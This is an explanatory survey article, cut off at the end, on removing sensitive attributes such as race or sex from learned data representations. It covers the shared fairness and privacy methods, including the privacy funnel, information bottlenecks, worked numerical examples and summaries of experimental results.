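# Removing a sensitive attribute from learned representations: the methods that fairness and privacy share

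## What it means to remove a sensitive attribute from data

Organisations often re-code personal records before a program uses them to make decisions. A bank condenses a loan file into a few scores, for example, and a streaming service condenses a viewing history into a row of numbers that summarises taste. Computer scientists call such a re-coding a representation. Removing a sensitive attribute means choosing a representation that carries no statistical trace of some property of the person, such as sex, race or political preference, while keeping as much of everything else as possible. Fairness researchers want this so that later decisions cannot depend on the property, while privacy researchers want to prevent anyone from working the property out. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) treats the fairness version, called fair representation learning,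 as a way of de-biasing data before anyone trains a model on it.

Four letters are enough to state the problem. S is the sensitive attribute. X is the original data about a person, and Z is the representation that takes its place. The encoder is the function that turns X into Z, with or without a random draw along the way. Y, the task label, is the outcome that somebody later wants to predict from Z, for instance whether a borrower will repay. (Privacy papers often write Y for the released data, a trap for anyone who reads both literatures.)

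### A loan and a list of films

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) uses the example of a loan. X is what the lender knows about the applicant, S might be race or gender, and Y is whether the applicant defaults or repays. Even if the lender does not want to discriminate, a model trained on past loans will pick up any pattern of discrimination in them, and it is hard for a person to inspect how the model makes its predictions.

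In the second case, published data revealed a sensitive attribute, and no decision was involved. Netflix published an eighth of its 2005 database of film ratings, without names, for a prediction contest. In *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov compared those records with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and found very strong matches for two of them. One of these two users had privately rated "Fahrenheit 9/11" and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, and those ratings revealed his political orientation, which his public ratings had not.

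That attack first identified the person, then read off their politics. The second step is attribute inference, which means guessing a person's S from a representation or a model's output, and it doesn't require knowing who the person is. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (Salamatian, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) measured this step separately, using television ratings from 1,218 American viewers, 744 Democrats and 474 Republicans. Given only whether a viewer liked each of the five most-watched shows, the best guess at the viewer's party was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "Democrat". The five answers revealed 0.191 of the roughly 0.96 bits of information needed to determine party. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (2014) cites work that inferred another attribute, gender, from film ratings with close to 80% accuracy.

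### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the column that holds S can leave information about S in the data, because other features that correlate with S act as proxies for it. A model can combine many weak correlations into one good guess. The Netflix file leaked information about politics even though it never had a column for it. McNamara and colleagues give the classic example of redlining, in which a lender uses the applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class.

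Proxies in a résumé can reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender even when the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 nameless variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnicities and two genders. Language models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of classification quality, at most 1) between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the ethnicity score fell from 0.972 with all the markers present to 0.130 after the researchers removed them, taking out languages last.

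Deleting one more column may not remove the attribute. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) did the equivalent by giving all 620 of their résumés the same language line and varying only the prose about community work and interests. Models still named the intended background in 75.7% of cases overall. They always named it when the cues were explicit, and did so in 8.6% to 69.0% of cases when the cues were faintest, depending on the model. An employer can blank out a field by rule, but must either delete a sentence about weekend volunteering entirely or keep it. Cues can also come from a language model rather than the applicant. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical qualifications under different names, and found that every model family produced wording associated with gender, which remains after the name is removed.

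Being able to recover S does not prove that a decision is unfair, and the hiring studies disagree about whether the models were biased. Tan and colleagues found that the models systematically favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on screening, with any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. They also showed that forcing a judge to pick a winner can produce a large apparent bias that disappears when ties are allowed. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so this artefact cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two studies also used different countries, models and cues. Removing S from the data avoids the dispute because decisions made from that data can no longer depend on S, whether or not a given model would have used it.

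### A three-score example

For example, let S be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X be a score of 1, 2 or 3.

| Score X | Chance when S=0 | Chance when S=1 | Chance that S=1, given the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A recipient sees only the score, with no column for S. The best guess is S=0 for a score of 1, S=1 for a score of 3, and a coin toss for a score of 2. This guess is right with probability 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a guess made without the score. The score gives 0.18 bits of information about S, roughly as much as the five television shows gave about party.

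Suppose the applicants who will repay are exactly those with X=3, and let the task label Y be 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. The base rate, the share of a group with Y=1, is then 0.1 for S=0 and 0.5 for S=1. Two standard criteria for judging a lender's decisions are demographic parity and equalised odds. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of applicants with Y=1 who are approved) and the same false positive rate (the share with Y=0 who are approved). A lender who approves exactly the applicants who will repay satisfies equalised odds, because the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups. The same lender's approval rates differ by 0.4 between the groups, which violates demographic parity, so the two criteria can conflict.

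### Whatever comes out of Z depends on S no more than Z does

Suppose that an encoder makes Z independent of S, so that each code z is equally likely in both groups. A recipient sees only Z and approves a person with code z with probability h(z), by any rule at all. Write Ŷ for the decision. Then

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=s)=\sum_z h(z)\,P(Z=z\mid S=s)\ \text{ is the same for } s=0 \text{ and } s=1,$$

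$$P(S=s\mid Z=z)=P(S=s)\ \text{ for every code } z.$$

The first line is demographic parity for every rule h. The second follows from Bayes' rule and prevents attribute inference, because seeing Z doesn't change an attacker's odds on S. Both results follow from the independence of Z and S, which is the basis of the connection between fairness and privacy.

Behind both lines stands a general fact, the data-processing inequality. S influences X, the encoder computes Z from X, and the recipient computes Ŷ from Z. In such a chain

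$$I(S;\hat Y)\le I(S;Z)\le I(S;X),$$

where I(A;B), the mutual information, is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and is zero exactly when they are independent. No later computation, however clever, can put back information about S that the encoder took out, because the recipient has no other route to S. The guarantee lapses if there is another route, such as a second file on the same people.

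In the three-score example, one encoder with this property makes Z record only whether the score is 2. A score of 2 has probability 0.3 in both groups, so Z is independent of S, and an attacker's accuracy falls back to 0.5. A lender who approves a share a of the people with score 2 and a share b of the rest approves 0.3a + 0.7b of each group. But scores of 1 and 3 now share a code, so the lender can no longer tell the people most likely to repay from the others with that code. The lender's best yes-or-no prediction of Y is right 70% of the time, the same as answering no for everyone. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) turned this trade-off between hiding S and keeping useful information into an optimisation problem, the privacy funnel.

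Real encoders usually leave some dependence behind, so the approximate version matters more in practice. McNamara and colleagues proved that the best possible guess at S caps the parity gap of every decision made from the cleaned data. For two groups of equal size the cap reads

$$\text{parity gap}\le 2\times(\text{best accuracy in guessing } S)-1.$$

Any decision can also serve as a guess about group membership, so the accuracy of the best guess limits the gap between the groups' approval rates. Suppose a rule approves 50% of one group and 10% of the other, and we guess that everyone approved belongs to the first group and everyone rejected to the second. The guess is right for 50% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 0.7. A rule with a wider gap would give a more accurate guess, but by assumption no guess is more accurate than 0.7. The raw scores in the example therefore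 allow a gap of at most 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which the lender with perfect foresight reaches. When the groups differ in size, the average of the two groups' accuracies replaces overall accuracy.

Makhdoumi and colleagues give the corresponding bound for privacy. For any function that measures an attacker's loss from a wrong belief about S and never exceeds L in absolute value, seeing Z lowers the expected loss by at most 2√2·L·√I(S;Z), where I(S;Z) is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Because of the square root, the bound is weak when the leak is small. A leak of 0.01 nats still allows a reduction of up to about 0.28 L.

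Both caps depend on a quantity that nobody observes directly, either the best achievable guess or the true mutual information. Testers therefore usually train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict S from Z. If the probe succeeds, it proves that Z still contains information about S, but a failure proves much less because a stronger probe might succeed. McNamara and colleagues criticize earlier methods for relying on this weaker kind of evidence, in which a particular learner's failure to be unfair was taken as evidence of fairness. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) defines a demographic parity certificate, which is meant to give a stronger guarantee by setting an upper limit on the disparity of any classifier that uses the representation.

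### One trusted party, many unknown recipients

A lender that trains one model for one purpose has little need to remove a sensitive attribute from its representations, since it can build a fairness constraint into the model. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that if only one task counts, the encoder might as well output the final yes or no. That single bit has the same accuracy and fairness as the representation it came from, but it is useless for any other task.

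Cleaning the data is useful when many parties will use it for purposes that nobody can list in advance. Pouget and colleagues describe a company whose leadership acts as data regulator and sets a fairness criterion. One team, the data producer, cleans the data once. The other teams, the data consumers, then train whatever models they like on the result without considering fairness. The alternative is to audit every model the teams build. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, also assume third parties with unknown objectives. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) keeps the division between producer and consumer and adds a limit on unfairness that holds with a confidence level the user sets.

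In McNamara and colleagues' loan example, a credit bureau is the producer, a bank is the user and a government authority is the regulator. The bureau does not need the bank's repayment records, which the bank may regard as its own property. Separating the roles also addresses the risk that a bank that cares only about profit could run the fairness test with a deliberately weak learner, making poorly cleaned data look fair. However, a single trusted party with full access to the sensitive attribute S could sometimes make better decisions, and McNamara and colleagues call the difference the cost of mistrust.

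In privacy applications, the recipient of the data is both a legitimate service and a potential attacker. A film recommender needs users' ratings to make recommendations but can also use them to infer users' politics, so encrypting the ratings in transit does not prevent the inference. The user, or someone the user trusts, must remove the sensitive information before releasing the data. Both fairness and privacy methods must first learn how the sensitive attribute S relates to the data X, which requires a sample of people whose S is known. Salamatian and colleagues suggest using people who have no privacy concerns and publish both S and X.

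### Where the idea began in fairness

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) started this line of work within machine learning. In 2011, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed that an impartial party map people to an intermediate representation from which vendors would build their classifiers. Their scheme required an agreed measure of how similar two people are, and it gave no way to map people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues, including Dwork, instead learned the mapping from examples.

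Their encoder uses prototypes, a set of K points in the same space as the data. A person lands on each prototype with a probability that falls off with distance, and Z is the prototype. Training moves the prototypes so as to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

- a parity loss, which adds up, over all prototypes, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of landing there;
- a reconstruction loss, the squared error in rebuilding X from the prototypes;
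- a prediction loss, the error in predicting Y from them.

The team tested the method on German credit records (1,000 people, with age as S), American census records (45,222 people, with gender as S) and hospital records (147,473 patients, with age as S). In a comparison with two earlier fair classifiers and plain logistic regression, the method made the gap in positive decisions very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. A linear probe predicted S much less accurately from Z than from the raw data, and in the census data no prototype's probability differed between men and women by more than 0.0027. The team also reused the census representation, which was trained with income as Y, to predict age. Compared with a predictor trained on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between men and women fell by more than 97%.

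The prototypes have since fallen out of use. By 2017, McNamara and colleagues already cited neural-network encoders trained in other ways. The three losses lasted longer. Pouget and colleagues write the field's general objective with the same three parts, and complain that many prominent methods set the reconstruction part to zero.

"Learning Fair Representations" (Zemel et al., 2013) claimed that its representation would turn any classification algorithm into a fair one, which is too strong. The parity loss compares only each group's average probability of being assigned to each prototype. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every man has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half the women have 0.99 and 0.01 and the other half 0.01 and 0.99. The averages agree, so the parity loss is zero, but anyone who receives the probabilities can tell every man from every woman. Someone who received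 only a single prototype, drawn at random according to those probabilities, would learn nothing about sex. In their reuse test, Zemel and colleagues passed on the probabilities. Their argument for fair decisions relies on a linear classifier, whose average output for each group depends only on the average probabilities, and their linear probe has the same limitation.

A representation that satisfies demographic parity in one population may violate it in another. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible distribution of the data, except the trivial one that gives everybody the same code. The three-score encoder, for example, works because a score of 2 is equally common in both groups. In a town where that score has probability 0.5 when S=0 and 0.3 when S=1, a lender who approves exactly the applicants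 with a score of 2 produces a gap of 0.2 in approval rates, although the same rule produces no gap where the encoder was built.

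## One optimisation problem for two goals

An encoder that gives everybody the same code hides the sensitive attribute S but keeps nothing useful. Privacy and fairness researchers therefore both treat the task as a constrained optimisation problem, in which they minimise leakage of S while keeping usefulness above a threshold.

### The privacy funnel and its fairness counterpart

The privacy funnel of Makhdoumi and colleagues is the problem

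$$\min_{P(Z\mid X)} I(S;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;Z)\ge R.$$

Here P(Z|X) is the encoder, which gives the probability of each code Z for each value of X, and R is the number of bits about X that the release must keep. The threshold applies to X as a whole because nobody has specified how the recipient will use the data.

Mutual information enters through a scoring rule, log-loss. An attacker announces a probability for every value of S and pays minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. The best announcement costs H(S), the entropy of S, on average before the attacker sees Z, and H(S|Z) afterwards. The saving is exactly I(S;Z). If the same rule scores the recipient's guesses about X, a cap of D on the average cost becomes the constraint I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − D. (An ordinary distortion limit in place of this one makes the problem convex, and so much easier to solve.)

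In a fairness problem the task is usually known, so the information to keep is about Y:

$$\min_{P(Z\mid X)} I(S;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Y;Z)\ge R.$$

In the three-score example there are only five ways to group the scores into codes, and they compare as follows, in bits.

| What Z records | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the score is 2 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0 |
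| Whether the score is 1 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Whether the score is 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| The score itself | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Recording whether the score is 2 keeps as much information about X as recording whether it is 3. With R = 0.8, the best grouping for the privacy funnel records whether the score is 2 and leaks nothing. That grouping is not allowed in the fairness problem with the same R, where the best grouping records whether the score is 3 and leaks 0.15 bits.

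Makhdoumi and colleagues solve the funnel with a greedy algorithm. It starts from Z = X and repeatedly merges the pair of codes that reduces leakage most when merged, as long as I(X;Z) stays above R. With R = 0.8, it merges scores 1 and 3 and reaches zero leakage. With R = 0.9, it can merge only scores 2 and 3, which leaves a leakage of 0.12.

A random encoder does much better if it releases the full score with probability 0.13, otherwise releases only whether the score is 2, and labels each release with its type. It also keeps 0.97 bits about X, but leaks only 0.13 × 0.18 ≈ 0.02 bits. The greedy algorithm cannot find this encoder because it only merges whole codes.

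### Two Lagrangians that differ in one term

The funnel has a flaw when a threshold gives way to a weight. Since Z depends on S only through X, the information in Z splits into two parts:

$$I(X;Z)=I(S;Z)+I(X;Z\mid S).$$

The last term is what Z reveals about X to someone who already knows S. Leaked bits about S therefore count as useful bits about X in the funnel's constraint. In the weighted form, which minimises I(S;Z) − αI(X;Z), each leaked bit adds a net 1 − α to the objective. Leakage has no net effect at α = 1 and improves the objective when α is above 1.

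Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, avoid this by setting the threshold on the conditional term. Their conditional privacy funnel is

$$\min I(S;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;Z\mid S)\ge r,$$

and their conditional fairness bottleneck is

$$\min\; I(S;Z)+I(X;Z\mid S,Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Y;Z\mid S)\ge r.$$

The fairness problem has an extra term for detail about X that relates to neither S nor the task. This detail is removed because it can make a model generalise badly.

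A Lagrangian replaces the threshold with a reward of λ for every bit kept. Splitting I(X;Z) into its parts then gives

$$\text{privacy:}\quad I(S;Z)-\lambda I(X;Z\mid S)=I(X;Z)-\gamma\, I(X;Z\mid S),$$

$$\text{fairness:}\quad I(S;Z)+I(X;Z\mid S,Y)-\lambda I(Y;Z\mid S)=I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Y;Z\mid S),$$

with γ = β = λ + 1. Both objectives penalise I(X;Z), and they differ only in whether the rewarded bits concern X or Y. The privacy version has the same minimisers as the weighted funnel with α = λ/(λ + 1), which always stays below 1. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022) generalises the pattern to one framework for complexity, leakage and utility, in which the utility target can be the data itself or a task.

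The fairness bottleneck can rank a leaky code above one with no leakage. In the example, recording whether the score is 2 and recording whether it is 3 both give an I(X;Z) of 0.88 bits, but I(Y;Z|S) is 0.23 bits for the first code and 0.73 bits for the second. The objective therefore ranks the second code higher at every positive β, even though it leaks and the first satisfies demographic parity exactly. The first code carries 0.66 bits of irrelevant detail, which the objective penalises as much as leaked bits. Putting parity first requires a separate constraint on leakage.

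### How a network with random outputs minimises them

The exact objectives require the overall distribution of Z and the distribution of X or Y given Z and S, which nobody can compute for data with many features. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues therefore use the variational approach named in their title. They replace these distributions with simpler approximations, which gives an upper bound on each objective (up to a constant), and minimise that bound instead.

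Their encoder is a neural network that computes a point μ(X) and adds Gaussian noise with a learned spread. Because the noise comes from a separate draw, gradient descent can still adjust the network. A second network, the decoder, receives Z together with S, and assigns probabilities to X (for privacy) or to Y (for fairness). For N people the privacy loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid x_i)\,\|\,q(Z)\big)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\log q(x_i\mid s_i,Z)\Big].$$

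The first part measures how far each person's distribution of codes lies from a fixed Gaussian q(Z) and bounds I(X;Z) from above. The second part rewards the decoder for reconstructing x_i. In the fairness loss, the decoder predicts y_i instead of x_i, and β replaces γ.

Since the decoder already has S, storing S in Z increases the first part of the loss without improving the reconstruction. Training therefore tends to remove S from Z, although no term in the loss measures I(S;Z) directly. The loss is the same as that of a standard variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into noisy codes and rebuilds it, except that the decoder also receives S. Engineers who already train such networks therefore need to change very little.

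### What the experiments found

The team tested the method on three datasets. The first was the American census records that Zemel and colleagues used, with sex as S and income as Y. The second was 70,000 images of handwritten digits in random colours, with colour as S and the digit as Y. The third was COMPAS, a set of 6,172 records of criminal defendants, where S is whether the defendant is African American and Y is whether they reoffended within two years. Raising γ or β kept more information but also leaked more of S.

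The privacy experiments compared the method with two earlier variational methods whose encoders take S as an input. The attacker was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Method, census data | Attacker's accuracy on sex | Estimated I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional privacy funnel | 0.60–0.64 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Privacy-preserving variational autoencoder | 0.79–0.93 | 0.29–0.63 |
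| Variational fair autoencoder | 0.81–0.95 | 0.28–0.44 |

Always guessing the majority sex is right 67% of the time, so the new codes contained nothing the forest could use to predict sex. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder's inputs, because an encoder that receives S can put information about S into Z that was not in X.

On COMPAS, the random forest recovered S almost perfectly from the two older methods' codes. From the new method's codes, its accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.56, close to the 0.51 achieved by guessing the majority class. However, the new method hid S from a logistic regression slightly less well than the other two, so testing with a linear attacker alone would have ranked the methods wrongly.

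For fairness, the method performed about as well as newer ones and hid S far better than the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues. A random forest recovered sex from the census prototypes with 98% accuracy, compared with 62% from the bottleneck's codes. On COMPAS, it recovered S with 99% accuracy from the prototypes and 52% from the codes. Hiding S also reduced the forest's accuracy in predicting reoffending from 0.67 to 0.58.

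Changing β had no clear effect on equalised odds in the census data. The objective penalises I(S;Z), but a low I(S;Z) does not guarantee a low I(S;Z|Y), the dependence between S and Z among people with the same task label.

*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses the same conditional reward, I(Y;Z|S), for data about people in networks, and found that dropping the reward worsened the demographic parity measure by over 30% on one dataset. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) extends the privacy side to face recognition.

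### Fair prediction with equalised odds as the constraint

Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, had already put I(S;Z|Y) into an optimisation problem of this kind:

$$\max_{P(Z\mid X)} I(Y;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(S;Z\mid Y)\le C,\quad I(X;Z)\le D.$$

With C = 0, every prediction made from Z satisfies equalised odds. The cap on I(X;Z) guards against overfitting. In the three-score example, a code that records whether the score is 3 solves the problem for C = 0 and any D of at least 0.88, because it equals Y. The same code leaks 0.15 bits about S by the funnel's measure.

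Their algorithm updates three distributions in turn: the encoder, the overall distribution of Z, and the distribution of Y given Z. It provably converges only when the weight on the fairness term is small. Ghassami and colleagues suggest this may reflect an inherent limit on how fair a predictor of given accuracy can be. Such a limit may well exist, but an algorithm's failure to converge is weak evidence for it, since a different algorithm might succeed. Ghassami and colleagues left tests on real data to future work.

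### Perfect parity and perfect privacy are the same constraint

*On Information Theoretic Fairness* (Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund, 2024) starts from the observation that privacy researchers call the condition I(S;Z) = 0 perfect privacy, while fairness researchers call it perfect demographic parity. Any theorem about the best zero-leakage code therefore applies to both fields, although what the constraint protects in practice can differ.

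They study two problems under this constraint. In the first, the encoder maximises I(Y;Z) with a cap on I(X;Z). In the second, it maximises I(Y;Z|S) with a cap on I(X;Z|S,Y), as in the fairness bottleneck but with leakage fixed at zero. Their encoders may use S and Y as well as X. The functional representation lemma then guarantees a code Z that is independent of S and, together with S, determines Y.

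The lemma gives this code in the three-score example:

| Group and score | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S=0, score 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S=0, score 1 or 2 | 0 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| S=1, score 3 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| S=1, score 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both groups the codes A, B and C have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so Z reveals nothing about S. Everyone with code A will repay, half of those with code B will, and nobody with code C will. Z keeps 0.48 bits of information about Y, compared with 0.19 for the best zero-leakage code built from X alone, and the best prediction of Y from Z is right 80% of the time instead of 70%. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound that is also 0.48 bits here, so no zero-leakage code can keep more.

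This encoder needs each person's S whenever it runs, and its guarantee can fail when someone knows the outcome as well as the code. Code B contains only people with S=0 who will not repay and people with S=1 who will, so a lender who later sees whether a borrower with code B repaid learns that borrower's S with certainty.

The 2025 paper also relaxes the constraint to I(S;Z) ≤ ε. For some datasets, a representation that leaks nothing about S is also useless, and allowing a little leakage can then recover a good deal of usefulness.

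### What the trade-off weight does

Each of these problems has a curve of best possible trade-offs between leakage and usefulness. A small γ or β gives a point near the low-leakage end, and raising either moves the solution towards full disclosure.

The selected encoding can change abruptly as γ increases. Among the five groupings in the example, the privacy Lagrangian selects the zero-leakage code at γ = 1.3 and the full score at γ = 1.4. Leakage jumps from 0 to 0.18 bits, although random encoders can reach some of the levels in between. The value 1.3 is specific to this dataset.

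Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, make the same complaint about earlier methods, including those of Zemel and colleagues and Madras and colleagues. They show that these methods approximately minimise a single Lagrangian with fixed weights, and that the weights have no clear relation to a limit on unfairness. A user who wants to set such a limit must train many models and check which ones meet it.

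Song and colleagues instead let the user set the limit ε and solve

$$\max I(X;Z\mid S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(S;Z)<\varepsilon.$$

During training, the weight rises whenever the estimated leakage exceeds ε. A single run produced more informative representations than a search over 25 weight settings, with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. In a test with several fairness limits, each set to 0.1, measured leakage was 0.08 for demographic parity and 0.09 for equalised odds. However, this control depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The tighter estimate relies on a trained adversary and is a true upper bound only if that adversary is optimal.

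The shape of the curve helps in choosing a point on it. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies the trade-off between usefulness and unfairness, which it measures as I(S;Ŷ|Y), where Ŷ is the prediction. It proves that the curve is concave once predictors may randomise and disclose the random draw. Each further cut in unfairness then reduces usefulness by at least as much as the last cut of the same size. Mixing two deterministic predictors can get arbitrarily close to any point on the curve. The funnel's curve is also concave, because mixing two encoders averages both their leakage and their usefulness.

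Comparisons between two methods should therefore cover their whole trade-off curves, because a method with lower leakage at one weight may have kept less useful information. A poor result on a measured curve can also reflect either a real conflict in the data or an optimiser that stopped too early.

### What the shared form leaves open

The same form of optimisation problem can target different kinds of independence. Penalising I(S;Z) pushes towards demographic parity, while penalising I(S;Z|Y) pushes towards equalised odds. The lender with perfect foresight in the example satisfies only equalised odds.

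The optimisation problem also doesn't settle how to measure dependence. *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) formulates the privacy funnel with f-divergences, a broad family of measures that includes mutual information. Because mutual information is an average, it can hide serious harm to a few people. For example, if S is a fair coin toss, a release that discloses S outright for one person in a thousand, and nothing about anyone else, leaks only 0.001 bits.

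The choice of solver is also open, but no efficient solver can work for every dataset unless P = NP. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, prove this for both the funnel and its Lagrangian by converting a standard hard problem, finding k mutually connected points in a network, into a privacy funnel problem. Under the same assumption, no efficient solver can guarantee even an approximate answer in the worst case if the error must shrink like 1/n², where n is the number of values of X. The result does not rule out good solutions for particular datasets, but it explains why greedy and gradient methods guarantee only local optima.

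In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) require zero leakage, I(S;Z) = 0, while capping I(X;Z), which removes the need to search for a weight that achieves zero leakage. They prove that their algorithm converges under suitable conditions, but only to a point that no small change can be expected to improve, which may not be the best code overall.

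## Choosing which independence to require

Anyone setting up one of these optimisation problems must choose which dependence between S and Z to penalise. Marginal independence requires Z to have the same distribution in every group. Conditional independence requires this only among people with the same task label Y. In the three-score example, a code that records whether the score is 2 satisfies marginal independence, and one that records whether it is 3 satisfies conditional independence. No useful code satisfies both when the groups' base rates differ.

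### Demographic parity or equalised odds

As before, let h(z) be the chance that a recipient approves someone with code z. Marginal independence gives demographic parity for every such rule. For conditional independence, the same argument applies to people with label y, whose approval rate in group s is

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=s)=\sum_z h(z)\,P(Z=z\mid Y=y,S=s).$$

Conditional independence makes the right-hand side the same for every s. That side is the true positive rate when y=1 and the false positive rate when y=0, so every rule h satisfies equalised odds.

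Parity alone can leave groups with very different error rates. In the example, a lender who approves everyone whose score is not 2 approves 70% of each group, including everyone who will repay. But among people who will not repay, the lender approves 67% of those with S=0 and only 40% of those with S=1.

To see why the two requirements conflict, write π₀ and π₁ for the base rates. Each group's codes are a mixture of the codes of people with Y=1 and the codes of people with Y=0, in proportions set by the base rate. Under conditional independence both groups mix the same two ingredients, so subtracting one mixture from the other gives

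$$P(z\mid S=1)-P(z\mid S=0)=(\pi_1-\pi_0)\,\big[P(z\mid Y=1)-P(z\mid Y=0)\big].$$

Marginal independence would make the left-hand side zero for every code, which happens only if the base rates are equal or Z carries no information about Y.

The same subtraction works for decisions. Under equalised odds, the parity gap equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the lender with perfect foresight, the gap is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A less accurate lender has a smaller gap, so equalised odds moves decisions part of the way towards parity. *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) calls this result partially equalised outcomes.

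### The minimum error under parity

Demographic parity also limits accuracy. Suppose that a lender approves a share r of both groups, and let e₀ and e₁ be the groups' error rates. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only through wrong decisions, so each error rate is at least the distance between r and that group's base rate. Adding the two gives

$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|\pi_0-r|+|r-\pi_1|\;\ge\;|\pi_1-\pi_0|.$$

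In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound for every encoder and decision rule. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more. The bound does not depend on group size, so a small group can have all the errors while overall accuracy looks good. If a tenth of applicants belong to a group with an error rate of 0.4 and the rest have no errors, the overall error rate is only 0.04.

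The base-rate gap in the running example is 0.4, and an encoder that sees S can reach this minimum. For instance, it can let the lender approve everyone who will repay, plus four-ninths of the people with S=0 who will not. The lender then approves half of each group, with e₀ = 0.4 and e₁ = 0. With the three-code encoder described earlier, the lender gets this result by approving codes A and B. If it approves only code A, all the errors fall on the group with S=1, where it refuses four out of five people who would repay. In both cases, people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

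An encoder that sees only X cannot do as well. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the chances of approval for the three scores. Equal approval rates require h₁ = h₃, because a score of 1 is as much commoner in one group as a score of 3 is in the other. The errors then add up to

$$e_0+e_1=0.8h_1+0.6h_2+0.6(1-h_3)=0.6+0.2h_1+0.6h_2\;\ge\;0.6.$$

The minimum of 0.6 comes from refusing everyone. Parity therefore costs 0.4, and withholding S from the encoder costs another 0.2. (Transport methods, which a later section covers, can attain the 0.4 by moving both groups onto a common distribution.)

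Approximate parity allows lower error rates than exact parity. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. If the lender in the example is allowed a parity gap of 0.2, it can reduce the sum from 0.6 to 0.3 without using S, by approving half of the people with a score of 3 and nobody else.

The bound is often far below the error that real models make. Zhao and Gordon predicted income from American census records in which 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a base-rate gap of 0.20. An ordinary network's error rates added up to 0.275, so the bound did not force any loss of accuracy. Training against an adversary that tried to guess sex cut the parity gap from 0.19 to 0.03 and raised the sum only to 0.295. Making the adversary's weight ten times larger raised the sum much more, to 0.360, but reduced the parity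 gap by only another 0.004.

Their paper also shows that marginal independence keeps the two groups' error rates close together if the best decision rules for the groups are similar and the labels contain little noise. In the census test, however, the difference between the error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112 at the strongest setting.

### Seven tests of the two requirements

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, compared the two requirements on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks were:

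- high income in the American census, with sex as S;
- a high-level occupation in the Dutch census, with sex as S;
- a high violent crime rate in American communities, where S is whether the Black share of the population is above the median;
- default on Taiwanese credit cards, with sex as S;
- reoffending in COMPAS, with race as S.

The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as S.

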